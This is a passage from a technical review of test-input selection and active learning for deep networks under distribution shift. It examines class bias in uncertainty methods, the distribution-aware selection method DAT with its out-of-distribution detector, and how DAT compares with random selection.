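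Uncertainty methods can also fail when a network relies on a misleading clue. If a network has learned to recognise ocelots by the scrub behind them, it will confidently mistake a fox in front of scrub for an ocelot. An uncertainty method will then pass over that image, although labelling it would correct the mistake. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) warns that choosing labels by uncertainty can reinforce such biases. It proposes adding up the uncertainty over each source of data, such as a wildlife camera, rather than ranking inputs one by one.

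But uncertainty selection can still beat random selection under a shift. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) trained models to mark defects in images while varying how common defects were in the pool and in later use. Selecting by entropy was never significantly worse than random selection and was often significantly better. When defects made up 5 per cent of the pool, it nearly tripled the F1 score for defects. Once a fifth of the pool was labelled, it had found about three quarters of the defects, while random selection would find about a fifth. When defects made up 95 per cent or more, the advantage was negligible.

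This closely resembles the crossover in the 2022 study. Uncertainty helps find useful inputs when they are rare, but a random draw finds them just as well when nearly every input is useful. However, entropy only lost its advantage on the defect images, whereas it fell far behind random selection on the altered digits. Only the class frequencies changed in the defect study, so the model had no unfamiliar kind of image to misjudge. The mismatch between the pool and later use hurt all the methods by similar amounts, so it had little effect on which one to choose.

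Uncertainty sampling has also beaten random selection when the inputs changed. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) transferred a damage-monitoring model between two sets of measurements under changing temperatures. In both directions, uncertainty sampling raised the F1 score faster than random selection with the same number of labels, and it produced a better final model. Unlike a plain image classifier, that system also corrected for some of the shift by learning a mapping to align the two sets of measurements.

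McEwen and colleagues say that active learning may do no better than random selection, or even do worse, from a cold start, with a large batch or under distribution shift. Test selection on a mostly OOD pool can involve all three, since the network has no labels from the new data and the whole batch is chosen at once. McEwen and colleagues also warn against comparing a method with a single random draw, because the reported performance of random sampling varies by up to 13 per cent between studies that use the same data and settings.

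## Do uncertainty methods favour some classes, and does that explain their losses?

Uncertainty methods select less evenly across classes than random selection. Hu and colleagues suspect this is one reason these methods lose when most of the pool is out-of-distribution (OOD). They found that uneven selection and poor results occurred together on heavily shifted data, but did not show that one causes the other. In other studies, changing only the class balance helped in some settings but not in others.

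### Measuring class bias

Hu and colleagues measure class bias as the variance of the class counts. If a method selects b inputs from K classes, and n_c of them belong to class c, the variance is:

> V = (1/K) Σ_c (n_c − b/K)²

Suppose 100 selected photographs show 30 ocelots, 30 gray foxes and 40 bobcats. An equal share would be 33.3 of each, so the counts differ from it by −3.3, −3.3 and 6.7. The average of the squared differences, which is the variance, is 22.22. Counts of 90, 5 and 5 have a variance of 1,605.55.

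The variance of the class counts grows with the number of labels. Counts of 300, 300 and 400 are in the same proportions as 30, 30 and 40, but their variance is 2,222, a hundred times as large. Comparing variances is therefore fair only between methods that had the same budget.

### What each method selects

Here are the average variances at several OOD shares:

| OOD share | Entropy | DeepGini | MCP | DSA | CES | Random |
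|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 479 | 430 | 361 | 279 | 213 | 189 |
| 70% | 409 | 366 | 263 | 259 | 208 | 186 |
| 50% | 371 | 339 | 241 | 255 | 208 | 179 |
| 30% | 327 | 309 | 224 | 257 | 208 | 177 |
| 10% | 299 | 301 | 212 | 266 | 209 | 177 |
| 0% | 393 | 385 | 217 | 269 | 214 | 178 |

The square root of each of these figures gives the typical deviation from an equal share, in labels per class. With a fully OOD pool, this is about 22 for entropy and about 14 for random selection. Random selection spreads labels most evenly across classes at every OOD share. Hu and colleagues write that the variances of entropy and DeepGini are more than twice those of the other methods. With a fully OOD pool, they are more than twice those of random selection and CES, but not those of MCP or DSA.

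The comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute variances. Random selection has a reported average variance of 189, but with ten equally common classes and the four budgets of the image experiments, it should be about 40. Hu and colleagues don't say which data sets and budgets the averages cover, and some of the pools may have had uneven classes before selection.

The uncertainty methods' preference for OOD inputs cannot explain why they lose when such inputs are plentiful. If 90 per cent of the pool is OOD, the OOD share of a method's selection can exceed the pool's by at most ten percentage points. Class bias is an attractive explanation partly because it can differ between methods even when the whole pool is OOD.

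### How a shift could skew the selection

Hu and colleagues attribute the class bias to the predicted probabilities, which become less reliable as the OOD share rises. But if the errors were spread evenly across classes, the selection would be roughly even. So the explanation also requires the shift to affect some classes differently from others.

There is good evidence that distribution shifts can push predictions towards particular classes. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, altered images in many ways and recorded how four networks classified them. Some alterations drew images from many classes towards one prediction, which they call an attractor class. Rotated digits tended to be classified as 2s and brightened digits as 8s. With small colour photographs, heavy noise often led to more "frog" predictions and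 blur to more "cat" predictions. Stronger alterations often made the predictions more lopsided. But brightening the colour photographs hardly changed the mix of predicted classes, so the effect depends on the data as well as the alteration.

The network's tendency to predict certain classes may also matter. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found similar patterns of confusion across 15 kinds of corruption on the same photographs, using classifiers that had already adjusted part of their internal processing to the new data. In an extreme case from *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), a network trained on 1,000 classes of photograph mostly classified quick sketches as classes that were not in the sketch collection.

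These studies concern the classes that a network predicts, whereas Hu and colleagues' variance concerns the true classes of the selected inputs. An invented example shows how one can skew the other. Suppose a new camera takes 100 blurred photographs of each of three species, and the network leans towards "bobcat". To keep the example simple, all photographs of a species get the same probabilities:

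| True species | P(ocelot) | P(gray fox) | P(bobcat) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocelot | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Gray fox | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Bobcat | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

The network classifies every animal as a bobcat. With 90 labels, entropy and DeepGini both select 90 ocelots, so the variance in the number selected per species is 1,800. They select no foxes, even though the network misclassifies every fox, because it is much more confident in those errors than in its errors on ocelots. Random selection picks about 30 of each species, and its variance averages about 14.

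MCP forms two clusters, one of photographs that the network places between ocelot and bobcat and one of those it places between gray fox and bobcat. It takes 45 from each, starting with the closest ties, and selects 45 ocelots, 45 foxes and no bobcats. The variance of the class counts is 450, well above random selection's. An uneven selection like this can still be sensible, because bobcats are the only species that the network already recognises.

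*GALAXY* (2022) analyses the same problem theoretically for two classes of very different sizes. If the network's decision boundary is in the wrong place, the most uncertain inputs can all lie on one side of the true boundary. In the worst case, an uncertainty method then takes its whole batch from the larger class, however many examples the smaller class has.

Class bias also occurs without a shift, however. Entropy's variance is 393 when the pool contains no OOD data, higher than at any OOD share from 10 to 50 per cent. Some classes, such as shirts and coats, probably look alike with or without a shift and supply most of the uncertain inputs. Adding a few altered images from every class would then make the selection more even. This would explain why the variance falls to 299 at an OOD share of 10 per cent, but Hu and colleagues don't report which classes each method favoured.

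### Does class bias cause the losses?

The evidence that class bias explains the losses looks strongest when the entire pool is OOD. Ranking the six methods from lowest to highest class variance gives the same order as ranking them from most to fewest top-three finishes: random selection, CES, DSA, MCP, DeepGini, entropy. But there are only six methods, and entropy and DeepGini are nearly the same.

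Class bias no longer matches losses when most of the pool is familiar. At an OOD share of 10 per cent, entropy came first far more often than random selection, even though its class variance was 299 and random selection's was 177. Class bias evidently does not make a method lose in general. Entropy was about equally biased at OOD shares of 0 and 60 per cent, with variances of 393 and 388, yet it came first more often than random selection at 0 per cent and less often at 60 per cent. The result at 0 per cent is weak evidence, because retraining gained nothing there on average, but the comparison suggests that something besides class bias changed.

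Hu and colleagues claim more narrowly that class balance helps when at least about 70 per cent of the pool is OOD. They reason that the network has learned little about such data, so a balanced selection teaches it more varied things. They introduce this as a conjecture, but in summarising their results they treat balance as a cause of the differences between methods. In their discussion, however, they say there is no clear sign that balanced data, or more OOD data, helps retraining. The discussion is more reliable, because they never varied class balance separately.

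Mixed retraining also limits the ways class bias could do harm, because old images make up most of the retraining set. Even if all 1,000 new images in the digit networks' largest budget showed the same digit, that digit's share of the set would rise only from 10 to 11.8 per cent, which is unlikely to make the network predict that digit far too often. Missing information is a more plausible problem. If the selection contains hardly any rotated 7s, the network has little chance to learn what they look like. Equal class counts alone would not solve this, since a hundred nearly identical 7s may teach the network little more than one would.

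Error rates might explain the losses instead. Hu and colleagues observe that the network misclassifies most of the inputs that uncertainty methods select, and suggest that this might also affect retraining. OOD share, error rate and class balance all change as the pool changes. A fully OOD pool holds OOD share constant, but the selected sets can still differ in error rate, class balance and the variety of images within each class.

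An experiment could separate these possibilities. Benchmark data already have labels, so researchers could build four selections of equal size from the same fully OOD pool:

1. the inputs that entropy would normally select, with their skewed class counts
2. random inputs with the same skewed class counts
3. the highest-entropy inputs within each class, with equal class counts
4. random inputs with equal class counts

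Let A be the accuracy after retraining. The total gap between the last selection and the first then splits into two parts:

> A(random, equal) − A(entropy, skewed) = [A(random, equal) − A(random, skewed)] + [A(random, skewed) − A(entropy, skewed)]

The first bracket measures the loss from skewed class counts, and the second measures the loss from choosing uncertain inputs within the same classes. If class bias explains the losses, the first bracket should be large and the second small, and entropy selection should perform about as well as random selection when class counts are equal. Repeating the test with equal shares of misclassified inputs in all four sets would also remove differences in error rate. Hu and colleagues' own test of distribution-aware selection (DAT) doesn't show whether class bias explains the losses, because it removed the OOD detector but kept the class matching.

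### Experiments that change the balance

Active-learning researchers have come closer to this experiment. In *Active Learning at the ImageNet Scale*, Emam, Chu and colleagues (2021) used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, to compare ordinary random selection with a version that used the true labels to take equal numbers from every class. Nobody could use the balanced version in practice, but it changes little besides the class balance.

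Emam and colleagues' result depended on how much of the network they trained. When they trained only the final layer, balanced random selection beat ordinary random selection by about six percentage points in every round. When they trained all the layers, balancing was not enough to beat ordinary random selection. The second result is closer to test selection, because Hu and colleagues also retrain the entire network, although Emam and colleagues started with networks pretrained without labels rather than with a finished classifier.

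Emam and colleagues also developed BASE, which selects an equal number of images for each class, choosing those nearest to that class's decision boundary. When only the final layer was trained, BASE beat even the balanced random selection that used true labels. So accuracy depends on which images a method selects within each class, as well as how many. When all the layers were trained, BASE was only about as accurate as the best methods that did not try to balance the classes.

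Balance made more difference in medical image segmentation, where a model outlines structures in a scan and most of the scan is background. *nnActive* (2025) compared plain random selection with versions that reserved a third or two thirds of their choices for regions containing foreground, the structures of interest. On a collection of heart scans with few labels, the final Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines on a scale up to 100, was:

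| Method | Final Dice score |
|---|---|
| Random | 80.3 |
| Random, one third foreground | 85.1 |
| Random, two thirds foreground | 86.7 |
| Entropy | 86.5 |

Reserving two thirds of the choices for foreground erased entropy's six-point lead over random selection. Selecting by uncertainty may have helped here mainly by finding the rare class, the opposite of the harm that Hu and colleagues suspect.

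Balancing the classes in an uncertainty method's selections can also help. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) tested entropy on 3D medical scans with and without class-balanced selection for part of each batch. Balancing a third or two thirds of the batch improved all the reported measures, and the larger share gave better segmentations. This is direct evidence that poor class balance can hurt an uncertainty method, but the result may not carry over to images of digits or clothing because background takes up so much of a medical scan.

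Results for other kinds of data are similar, but their cause is less certain. In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026), removing the class weights from a selection method lowered accuracy from 50.99 to 47.77 per cent on a text collection with very uneven classes. That accuracy measure weights every class equally, which favours balanced selection. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) attributes biased selection to unreliable uncertainty scores and reports higher accuracy with corrected ones. But the correction changes both the class balance and which inputs the method selects within each class. *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025) reports that earlier ways of weighting rare classes in object detection had mixed results, while balancing individual objects rather than whole images consistently helped.

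### When the true classes are uneven

A representative selection from a real pool can have very unequal class counts. If 80 per cent of the images in a pool show ocelots and 10 per cent each show foxes and bobcats, the class counts in a perfectly representative set of 100 have a variance of 1,089, so the set looks badly biased by Hu and colleagues' measure. Their image collections have roughly equal numbers in each class, so a representative selection from them also has nearly equal class counts, and their results can't show which of the two properties matters.

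Whether balancing helps also depends on how one measures success. Suppose 90 per cent of future photographs show ocelots and 10 per cent foxes, and that n labels for a species reduce its error rate to e^(−n/10). These numbers are invented, but they show the trade-off for a budget of 40 labels:

| Ocelot labels | Fox labels | Error over all photographs | Average of the two species' error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
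| 36 (representative) | 4 | 9.2% | 34.9% |
| 20 (balanced) | 20 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 31 | 9 | 8.1% | 22.6% |

Balancing makes the network worse on the average photograph but much better on foxes. Overall error is lowest when the selection has more fox labels than a representative one but fewer than a balanced one. Balance is a reasonable choice for a project focused on a rare cat, but may not be for one that needs an accurate count across all its photographs.

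Balancing can also do worse than random selection. In the defect-detection experiments of *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, the class-balancing method from *GALAXY* did significantly worse in many settings once the classes in the pool were no longer strongly imbalanced. Some of the loss may come from adapting that method to segmentation, so the result is not evidence against every form of balancing. *Active Learning under Label Shift* (2020) found that selecting a subsample worked better than weighting the training examples when the source data were imbalanced, but weighting worked better when the target data were.

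The true classes of the pool are also unknown before labelling. *Class-Balanced Active Learning for Image Classification* (2021) estimates them from the network's predicted probabilities, and *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) notes that its balanced methods also depend on the classifier's predictions. On shifted data, those predictions may cause the problem. In the invented bobcat example, adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of 49 ocelots, 16 foxes and 235 bobcats, when there are 100 of each. A method that set quotas by predicted species would find only predicted bobcats, and could not tell that two thirds of them were other species.

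## How does distribution-aware selection divide the labelling budget?

Distribution-aware test selection (DAT) splits the labelling budget between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and selects from each group by a different rule. Hu and colleagues designed it after finding that uncertainty methods did well on mostly ID pools and random selection did well on mostly OOD ones. DAT therefore takes the most uncertain ID candidates and a random sample of OOD candidates, which it matches to the test data by predicted class. The candidates are not marked as ID or OOD, so DAT needs an OOD detector to separate them.

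With a budget of n labels, DAT works as follows:

1. Run the OOD detector on every candidate to get a score between 0 and 1. Candidates that score above a threshold, δ, go into the OOD group, and the rest go into the ID group.
2. Give the ID group a number of labels in proportion to its share of the pool, up to a maximum of δ × n. The OOD group gets the remaining labels.
3. Rank the ID group by DeepGini, which is highest when the predicted probabilities are evenly spread, and take candidates from the top until that group's labels run out.
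4. Run the original network on the test inputs and count how often it predicts each class. Then draw 1,000 random subsets of the OOD group, each of the required size, and keep the one whose predicted classes are closest to those of the test inputs.
5. Combine the two selections and send them for labelling.

Hu and colleagues chose DeepGini because, on average, it ranked first more often than entropy or MCP when less than 70 per cent of the pool was OOD. That evidence doesn't quite match how DAT uses DeepGini. An uncertainty method can do well in a mixed pool by picking out the unfamiliar inputs, but DAT has already moved those into another group. The closest test of DeepGini on familiar inputs alone is the fully ID pool, where mixed retraining raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

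### An example with 100 labels

Suppose a reserve has 10,000 new photographs, 3,000 from its old cameras and 7,000 from new ones, and can pay for 100 labels. Let δ be 0.5, the default, and suppose the detector makes no mistakes. The old cameras took 30 per cent of the pool, which is below the 50 per cent cap, so DAT selects the 30 old-camera photographs with the highest DeepGini scores. The other 70 labels go to photographs from the new cameras.

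Suppose the network classifies half of the test photographs as ocelots, 30 per cent as gray foxes and 20 per cent as bobcats. A perfect match among 70 photographs would be 35 predicted ocelots, 21 foxes and 14 bobcats. A random draw with 30, 25 and 15 differs by 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. A draw with 36, 20 and 14 differs by only 2, so DAT would prefer it. Adding up the differences is only one way to measure the distance, and Hu and colleagues don't specify which measure they use. Making 1,000 draws takes little computation, because the network has to classify each candidate only once.

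If 8,000 of the photographs came from the old cameras instead, their 80 per cent share would exceed the cap. DAT would then give each group 50 labels, even though the new cameras took only a fifth of the photographs.

The number of ID labels in these examples comes from this formula:

> n_ID = n × min(δ, number of ID candidates ÷ number of all candidates)

The pseudocode from Hu and colleagues differs slightly from the formula, probably by mistake. The two agree when the ID share is above δ, but below δ the pseudocode sets the number of ID labels to δ times the ID share and leaves out n. In the first example, this would give the old cameras 0.15 of a label. Hu's doctoral thesis, *Label-Efficient Deep Learning Engineering* (2023), contains the same line.

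Putting n back into that line would give 15 labels, but the number of ID labels would then jump from about 25 to 50 as the ID share passed 50 per cent. The reasoning behind DAT doesn't justify such a jump. The formula above also fits the written description better, since Hu and colleagues say that the selected set should have a similar mix to the pool and describe δ as a limit on ID data. Anyone who wants to use DAT should check the rule in their released code.

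### How the detector learns what is unfamiliar

The detector learns by a method called outlier exposure. During training it sees familiar inputs with their labels, as any classifier does, along with examples of unfamiliar inputs, or outliers. It learns to classify the familiar inputs correctly and to give every class the same probability on the outliers. Hu and colleagues train it to minimise:

> L = E_ID[ℓ(f(x), y)] + 0.5 × E_outliers[ℓ_OE(f(x′))]

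E stands for an average over the examples. The ordinary classification loss, ℓ, is small when the network gives the correct class y a high probability. For an outlier x′ and K classes, the extra loss is the cross-entropy between a perfectly even prediction and the actual one:

> ℓ_OE(f(x′)) = −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ(x′)

With three species, an even prediction has an extra loss of 1.10, the lowest possible value. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have a loss of 3.08, so training pushes the network away from confident predictions on outliers. The outliers don't need species labels because the formula never uses their true class, but someone does have to know that they are outliers.

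After this training, Hu and colleagues fit a regression classifier to the network's scores for the familiar inputs and the outliers, and use it to sort new inputs into the two groups. The detector is separate from the network under maintenance, so building it does not change that network.

The choice of outliers matters a great deal. For the image collections, Hu and colleagues made the outliers by altering training images in all eight of the ways they used to create the OOD candidates. They used equal numbers of each kind, and as many altered images in total as originals, so 50,000 training digits gave 6,250 rotated images, 6,250 brightened ones and so on. None of these images was in the candidate set or the test set, but the detector was still trained on the same kinds of shift it would later have to detect.

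For the natural shifts, part of the new data was held back to train the detector. The camera-trap detector was trained on 20,000 photographs, twice as many as in the candidate set, taken by the same 48 new traps that supplied the candidates. A team would have to collect these photographs before DAT could select anything.

Hu and colleagues report each detector's AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input. A detector that guesses has an AUC-ROC of 50 per cent, and a perfect one has 100. Where there are two figures below, they belong to the two networks for that data set:

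| Data | Outliers for training the detector | AUC-ROC | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | Training images with the same eight alterations | 87.7%, 92.7% | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | Training images with the same eight alterations | 88.6%, 90.8% | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, colour photographs | Training images with the same eight alterations | 74.5%, 74.4% | 0.3 |
| IMDb, film reviews | Other reviews from the new sources | 68.9%, 70.4% | 0.5 |
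| Newsgroups, messages | Other messages from the new groups | 82.1%, 77.4% | 0.1 |
| iWildCam, camera traps | Other photographs from the new traps | 79.8% | 0.5 |

AUC-ROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't show how many inputs end up in the wrong group. For a rough idea, suppose that the ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUC-ROC of 90 per cent would then sort about 82 per cent of each group correctly with the best threshold. One with 74 per cent, as on CIFAR-10, would sort about 68 per cent correctly.

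### What the detector's mistakes do

Mistakes at this level could undo much of DAT's design. If the detector correctly sorts 70 per cent of the reserve's 3,000 photographs from old cameras and 70 per cent of its 7,000 from new ones, the ID group contains 2,100 familiar photographs and 2,100 unfamiliar ones. The group makes up 42 per cent of the pool, so it gets 42 labels.

DAT ranks this group by uncertainty, and the network will tend to be least certain about the unfamiliar half. Most of the 42 labels may therefore go to unfamiliar photographs chosen for their uncertainty, which is what DAT is meant to avoid. About nine of the 58 random labels go to photographs from the old cameras, whether or not the network already handles them well.

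The problem is clearest when the candidates are all OOD or all ID. Every candidate in the natural-shift experiments was OOD, so DAT could give labels to the ID group only through detector error. In a fully ID pool, a perfect detector would leave the OOD group empty, yet the cap would still reserve half of the labels for it when δ is 0.5. The pseudocode has no rule for this case. A real detector would avoid an empty group only by wrongly flagging some ID inputs as OOD. On a pool of ordinary digits, those inputs would receive 99 per cent of the labels, because δ was 0.01.

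A camera-trap project may not need a detector, since its staff usually know which camera took each photograph. Sorting by camera would avoid the detector's training and many of its errors. It would still miss some unfamiliar photographs, because old cameras also produce them when the seasons or the animals change.

### One setting, two jobs

The setting δ is both the detector's threshold and the cap on the ID share of the labels. Lowering it has two effects: fewer candidates count as familiar, and fewer labels can go to those that do. The formula gives these numbers of ID labels for a budget of 100:

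| ID share according to the detector | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 30% | 1 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 80% | 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

With the MNIST setting of 0.01, uncertainty hardly affects which inputs are selected, because even the largest budget in the digit experiments, 1,000 labels, allows only ten ID labels. DAT is then almost the same as class-matched random selection from the OOD group.

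This is still very different from random selection from the whole pool. If half of the digits are OOD, a random selection of 100 contains about 50 OOD digits, while DAT with an accurate detector selects 99. Hu and colleagues write that DAT takes "slightly more OOD data", which understates the difference in this setting.

The stated reason for lowering δ is that the detector may not separate the two kinds of data perfectly. If that were the main reason, the least accurate detectors should need the lowest settings, but δ was 0.01 for digits and 0.3 for CIFAR-10, even though the digit detectors were much more accurate. The film-review detectors were the least accurate of all and kept the default of 0.5.

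A better explanation may be how much the network can still learn from familiar inputs. The digit networks already classified 98 to 99 per cent of ordinary digits correctly, so labelling more of them would help little, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified about one familiar photograph in seven. If this is right, the best δ depends on the network's accuracy as well as the detector's, but Hu and colleagues did not test that.

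They found their lower settings by experiment, and they acknowledge that finding a better δ takes additional labelling, which is a weakness in a method for saving labels. They don't say which data they used. If they used the test data, DAT had an advantage over methods with no such setting to adjust. They suggest that teams could learn good values from past shifts. A reserve could try this with labelled photographs from the last time it replaced its cameras, as long as the next change resembles the last one.

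It would also help to set the OOD threshold separately from the cap on ID labels. Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, also used outlier exposure but set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the detector's scores on familiar data, so about one familiar input in a hundred counts as OOD. A team can set this threshold without any labels from the new data. However, it controls only how many familiar inputs are counted as OOD, and a weak detector could still put many unfamiliar inputs in the ID group.

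### Shifts that nobody expected

Outside an experiment, a team may not know what the next shift will look like. It might prepare a detector for rotated or brightened photographs and then receive photographs taken through fog. Hu and colleagues argue that outlier exposure also works on outliers unlike those in the training data, and they have some evidence from a different set of detectors.

Those detectors were trained with unrelated images as outliers, using pictures of clothing for digits and photographs of house numbers for CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues used them to check that the alterations changed the data distribution. For CIFAR-10, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the training images' detector scores was 0.57 for rescaled photographs, 0.21 for brightened ones and 0.07 for ordinary test photographs.

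The detectors had therefore picked up changes they had never trained on, some much more strongly than others. This is encouraging, but a difference between two sets of scores doesn't show that a threshold can separate them well. Hu and colleagues built DAT with detectors already trained on the relevant shift. A fairer test for unexpected shifts would be to train the detector on seven of the alterations and run DAT on the eighth.

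### Matching classes with unreliable predictions

DAT has no labels when it chooses the OOD inputs, so it has to match the classes the network predicts. Those predictions are often wrong on OOD inputs, so a subset can match the predicted classes perfectly and still contain very few examples of some true class.

Inaccurate predictions do limited damage because DAT chooses only among random subsets. If the network classifies every new photograph as a bobcat, for example, all 1,000 subsets match equally well, and DAT keeps the first, which is an ordinary random sample. So when the predictions carry no information, this part of the method amounts to random selection from the OOD group. An uncertainty ranking can do much worse, since it may fill the whole budget with one species.

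When the predictions are informative, the benefit depends on the number of classes. With ten equally common predicted classes, the class counts in a random sample of 100 have an average variance of 9. Choosing the closest match from 1,000 such samples would reduce this to about 1. With 182 equally common classes and 300 labels, it would reduce the variance by only about 30 per cent, because a random sample is very unlikely to match so many classes closely at once. The matching step would probably help little in a camera-trap project with many species.

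The step copies the mix of predicted classes in the test data, although Hu and colleagues describe it as making the selection more balanced. If the network classifies 90 per cent of the test photographs as ocelots, DAT looks for a subset in which about 90 per cent are predicted ocelots. In a mixed pool, the test data also include familiar inputs, but the subset comes only from the OOD group. That group's class mix can differ from that of the full test data even if every prediction is correct.

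DAT also uses information that the other methods don't, because it matches its selection to the test data. It uses only the test inputs, so the test labels don't affect the selection. In these experiments the candidates have the same mixture as the test data, so a team without a separate test set could use the candidates' predicted classes instead.

### Which unfamiliar inputs are worth labelling?

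DAT reserves labels for OOD inputs on the assumption that the network should handle them. Berend assumes nearly the opposite, that an error on an OOD input may have nothing to do with the network's task. The two papers use similar alterations and the same kind of detector, but DAT prioritizes OOD inputs while Berend filters them out.

Berend studied software that tests networks by generating new inputs. The software applies one of eight alterations to a training image and checks whether the network still classifies it correctly. The altered image goes back into the pool for further alteration if the network classifies it correctly, it increases coverage, and the detector still rates it as similar to the training data. If the network misclassifies it, the detector's score determines whether the error counts as relevant.

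This filter removed very different shares of the errors, depending on the data and on the coverage measure that guided the search. The simpler of the two measures, neuron coverage, is based on how many neurons the inputs activate:

| Data | Coverage measure | Errors before filtering | Errors after filtering | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neuron coverage | 24,646 | 10,983 | 55.4% |
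| CIFAR-10 | KMNC | 3,656 | 3,299 | 9.8% |
| MNIST | Neuron coverage | 12,332 | 10,757 | 12.8% |
| MNIST | KMNC | 2,395 | 2,210 | 7.7% |

Berend then retrained networks on the original training data plus 10,000 of the errors, and tested them on 2,000 other errors. Networks retrained on ID errors were 10.05 per cent more accurate than those retrained on errors chosen without regard to distribution. Retraining on OOD errors alone lowered accuracy by 54.62 per cent on average.

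This appears to contradict the 2022 study, where mixed retraining on a fully OOD pool raised accuracy on new data by about 26 points with a 10 per cent budget. Both experiments included old training data, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference. The test data probably matter more. Hu and colleagues tested on inputs with the same shift as the candidates, so labels for OOD inputs were bound to be relevant. Berend tested on errors that all the testing tools had found, but did not report how many were OOD. If most were ID, the networks retrained on OOD errors were tested mainly on a different kind of input.

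An OOD score measures how unfamiliar an input is, and a valid input can be as unfamiliar as a meaningless one, so neither result shows that OOD inputs are generally good or bad training data. A 6 tilted by 20 degrees is still a 6, but a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so its old label is wrong. A photo of an ocelot in fog and one taken through a mud-covered lens may both get high scores, but an expert can identify an animal only in the first.

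Automated checks of validity are not yet accurate enough to settle such cases. *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness* (2024) assessed four input validators, programs meant to recognise invalid test inputs, and found accuracies between 49 and 77 per cent. Guessing would be right half the time if valid and invalid inputs were equally common. The study also treats inputs as invalid when they fall outside the distribution the network has learned, so even a perfect validator of that kind would reject the foggy ocelot, which is the sort of photograph the reserve needs to label.

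For test selection, it is usually safer to leave this judgement to the person who labels the inputs. An expert can reject a muddy photograph in a few seconds and label another, but if a filter removed the foggy ocelots, nobody would notice. The expert can tell if a photograph can be labelled correctly, but the label may not be worth paying for unless similar photographs will keep coming. If the fog came from a faulty lens that the reserve has since replaced, even a correct label may be of little use.

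## Does distribution-aware selection beat random selection?

Distribution-aware selection (DAT) outperformed random selection in the experiments that introduced DAT, most clearly when 70 to 90 per cent of the candidates were out-of-distribution (OOD). In a later benchmark by another research group, where at most half of the candidates in each pool were OOD, the two methods performed about equally well. Random selection is the right comparison for mostly OOD pools because it was the best of the older methods on those pools and needs no OOD detector.

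### Altered images

Hu and colleagues added DAT to their comparison of selection methods on altered digits, clothing and colour photographs. There are again 192 cases at each OOD share. With seven methods competing, equally good ones would each come first about 27 times and reach the top three about 82 times. These are the counts for all three image collections together:

| OOD share | DAT first | Random first | DAT in top three | Random in top three | DeepGini in top three |
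|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66 | 51 | 152 | 136 | 33 |
| 90% | 82 | 41 | 157 | 136 | 39 |
| 80% | 86 | 28 | 161 | 124 | 46 |
| 70% | 79 | 32 | 150 | 114 | 51 |
| 60% | 51 | 33 | 110 | 86 | 73 |
| 50% | 58 | 22 | 112 | 83 | 84 |
| 30% | 50 | 11 | 88 | 47 | 129 |
| 10% | 38 | 7 | 61 | 29 | 150 |

At OOD shares of 70 per cent or more, DAT had the most first-place and top-three finishes on each of the three collections. Its lead over random selection was smaller in top-three finishes than in first places, so random selection must often have come second or third.

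When OOD inputs are scarce, the uncertainty methods do better than DAT. At an OOD share of 30 per cent, DAT had more first places (50) than any other single method, but entropy, DeepGini and MCP had 113 between them, and each reached the top three more often than DAT. Hu and colleagues call DAT the best method on average "regardless of the distribution shift and dataset". This is too strong, because on CIFAR-10 DeepGini reached the top three in an average of 39 cases out of 64, compared with 31 for DAT.

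DAT's lead over random selection is smallest when the whole pool is OOD, which is where a better method is most needed. On the digits, DAT came first 23 times in that pool and random selection 22, compared with 34 and 9 when 80 per cent of the pool was OOD. This is possibly because only a mixed pool contains familiar inputs for DAT to avoid. With the setting used for digits, DAT uses at least 99 per cent of its labels on inputs that the detector classifies as OOD, while random selection uses about a fifth of its labels on familiar digits when the pool is 80 per cent OOD.

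That is probably not the whole explanation, because the lead on digits should then keep growing as familiar inputs become more common. Instead, it disappears at 60 per cent OOD, where each method came first 12 times and random selection reached the top three slightly more often. Hu and colleagues do not explain the sudden change.

### Five times better than which method?

Hu and colleagues write that DAT is five times better than the worst method, which they say is random selection, and twice as good as the second-best, MCP. The factor of five is about right for the comparison with DSA, but not for the comparison with random selection.

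The error seems to come from misplaced columns in the preprint's table. At OOD shares of 70 to 100 per cent, the row of totals has random selection's counts under CES, CES's counts under DSA, and DSA's counts under random selection. With a fully OOD pool, for example, random selection came first 22 times on digits, 16 times on clothing and 13 times on colour photographs, which makes 51, but the total under its name is 16. At lower OOD shares, the totals also differ from the sums of the rows for the separate collections, by up to eight cases.

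The counts for the separate collections give these averages over all eleven OOD shares:

| Method | Average first places out of 192 |
|---|---|
| DAT | 61.5 |
| MCP | 26.1 |
| DeepGini | 25.8 |
| Entropy | 25.7 |
| Random | 24.2 |
| CES | 16.4 |
| DSA | 12.4 |

DAT came first about two and a half times as often as random selection. Hu and colleagues published the study as a journal article in July 2022, and its abstract repeats the figure of "up to five times" without naming the method. Anyone quoting the totals should check them against the journal's version of the table.

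### How strong are the counts?

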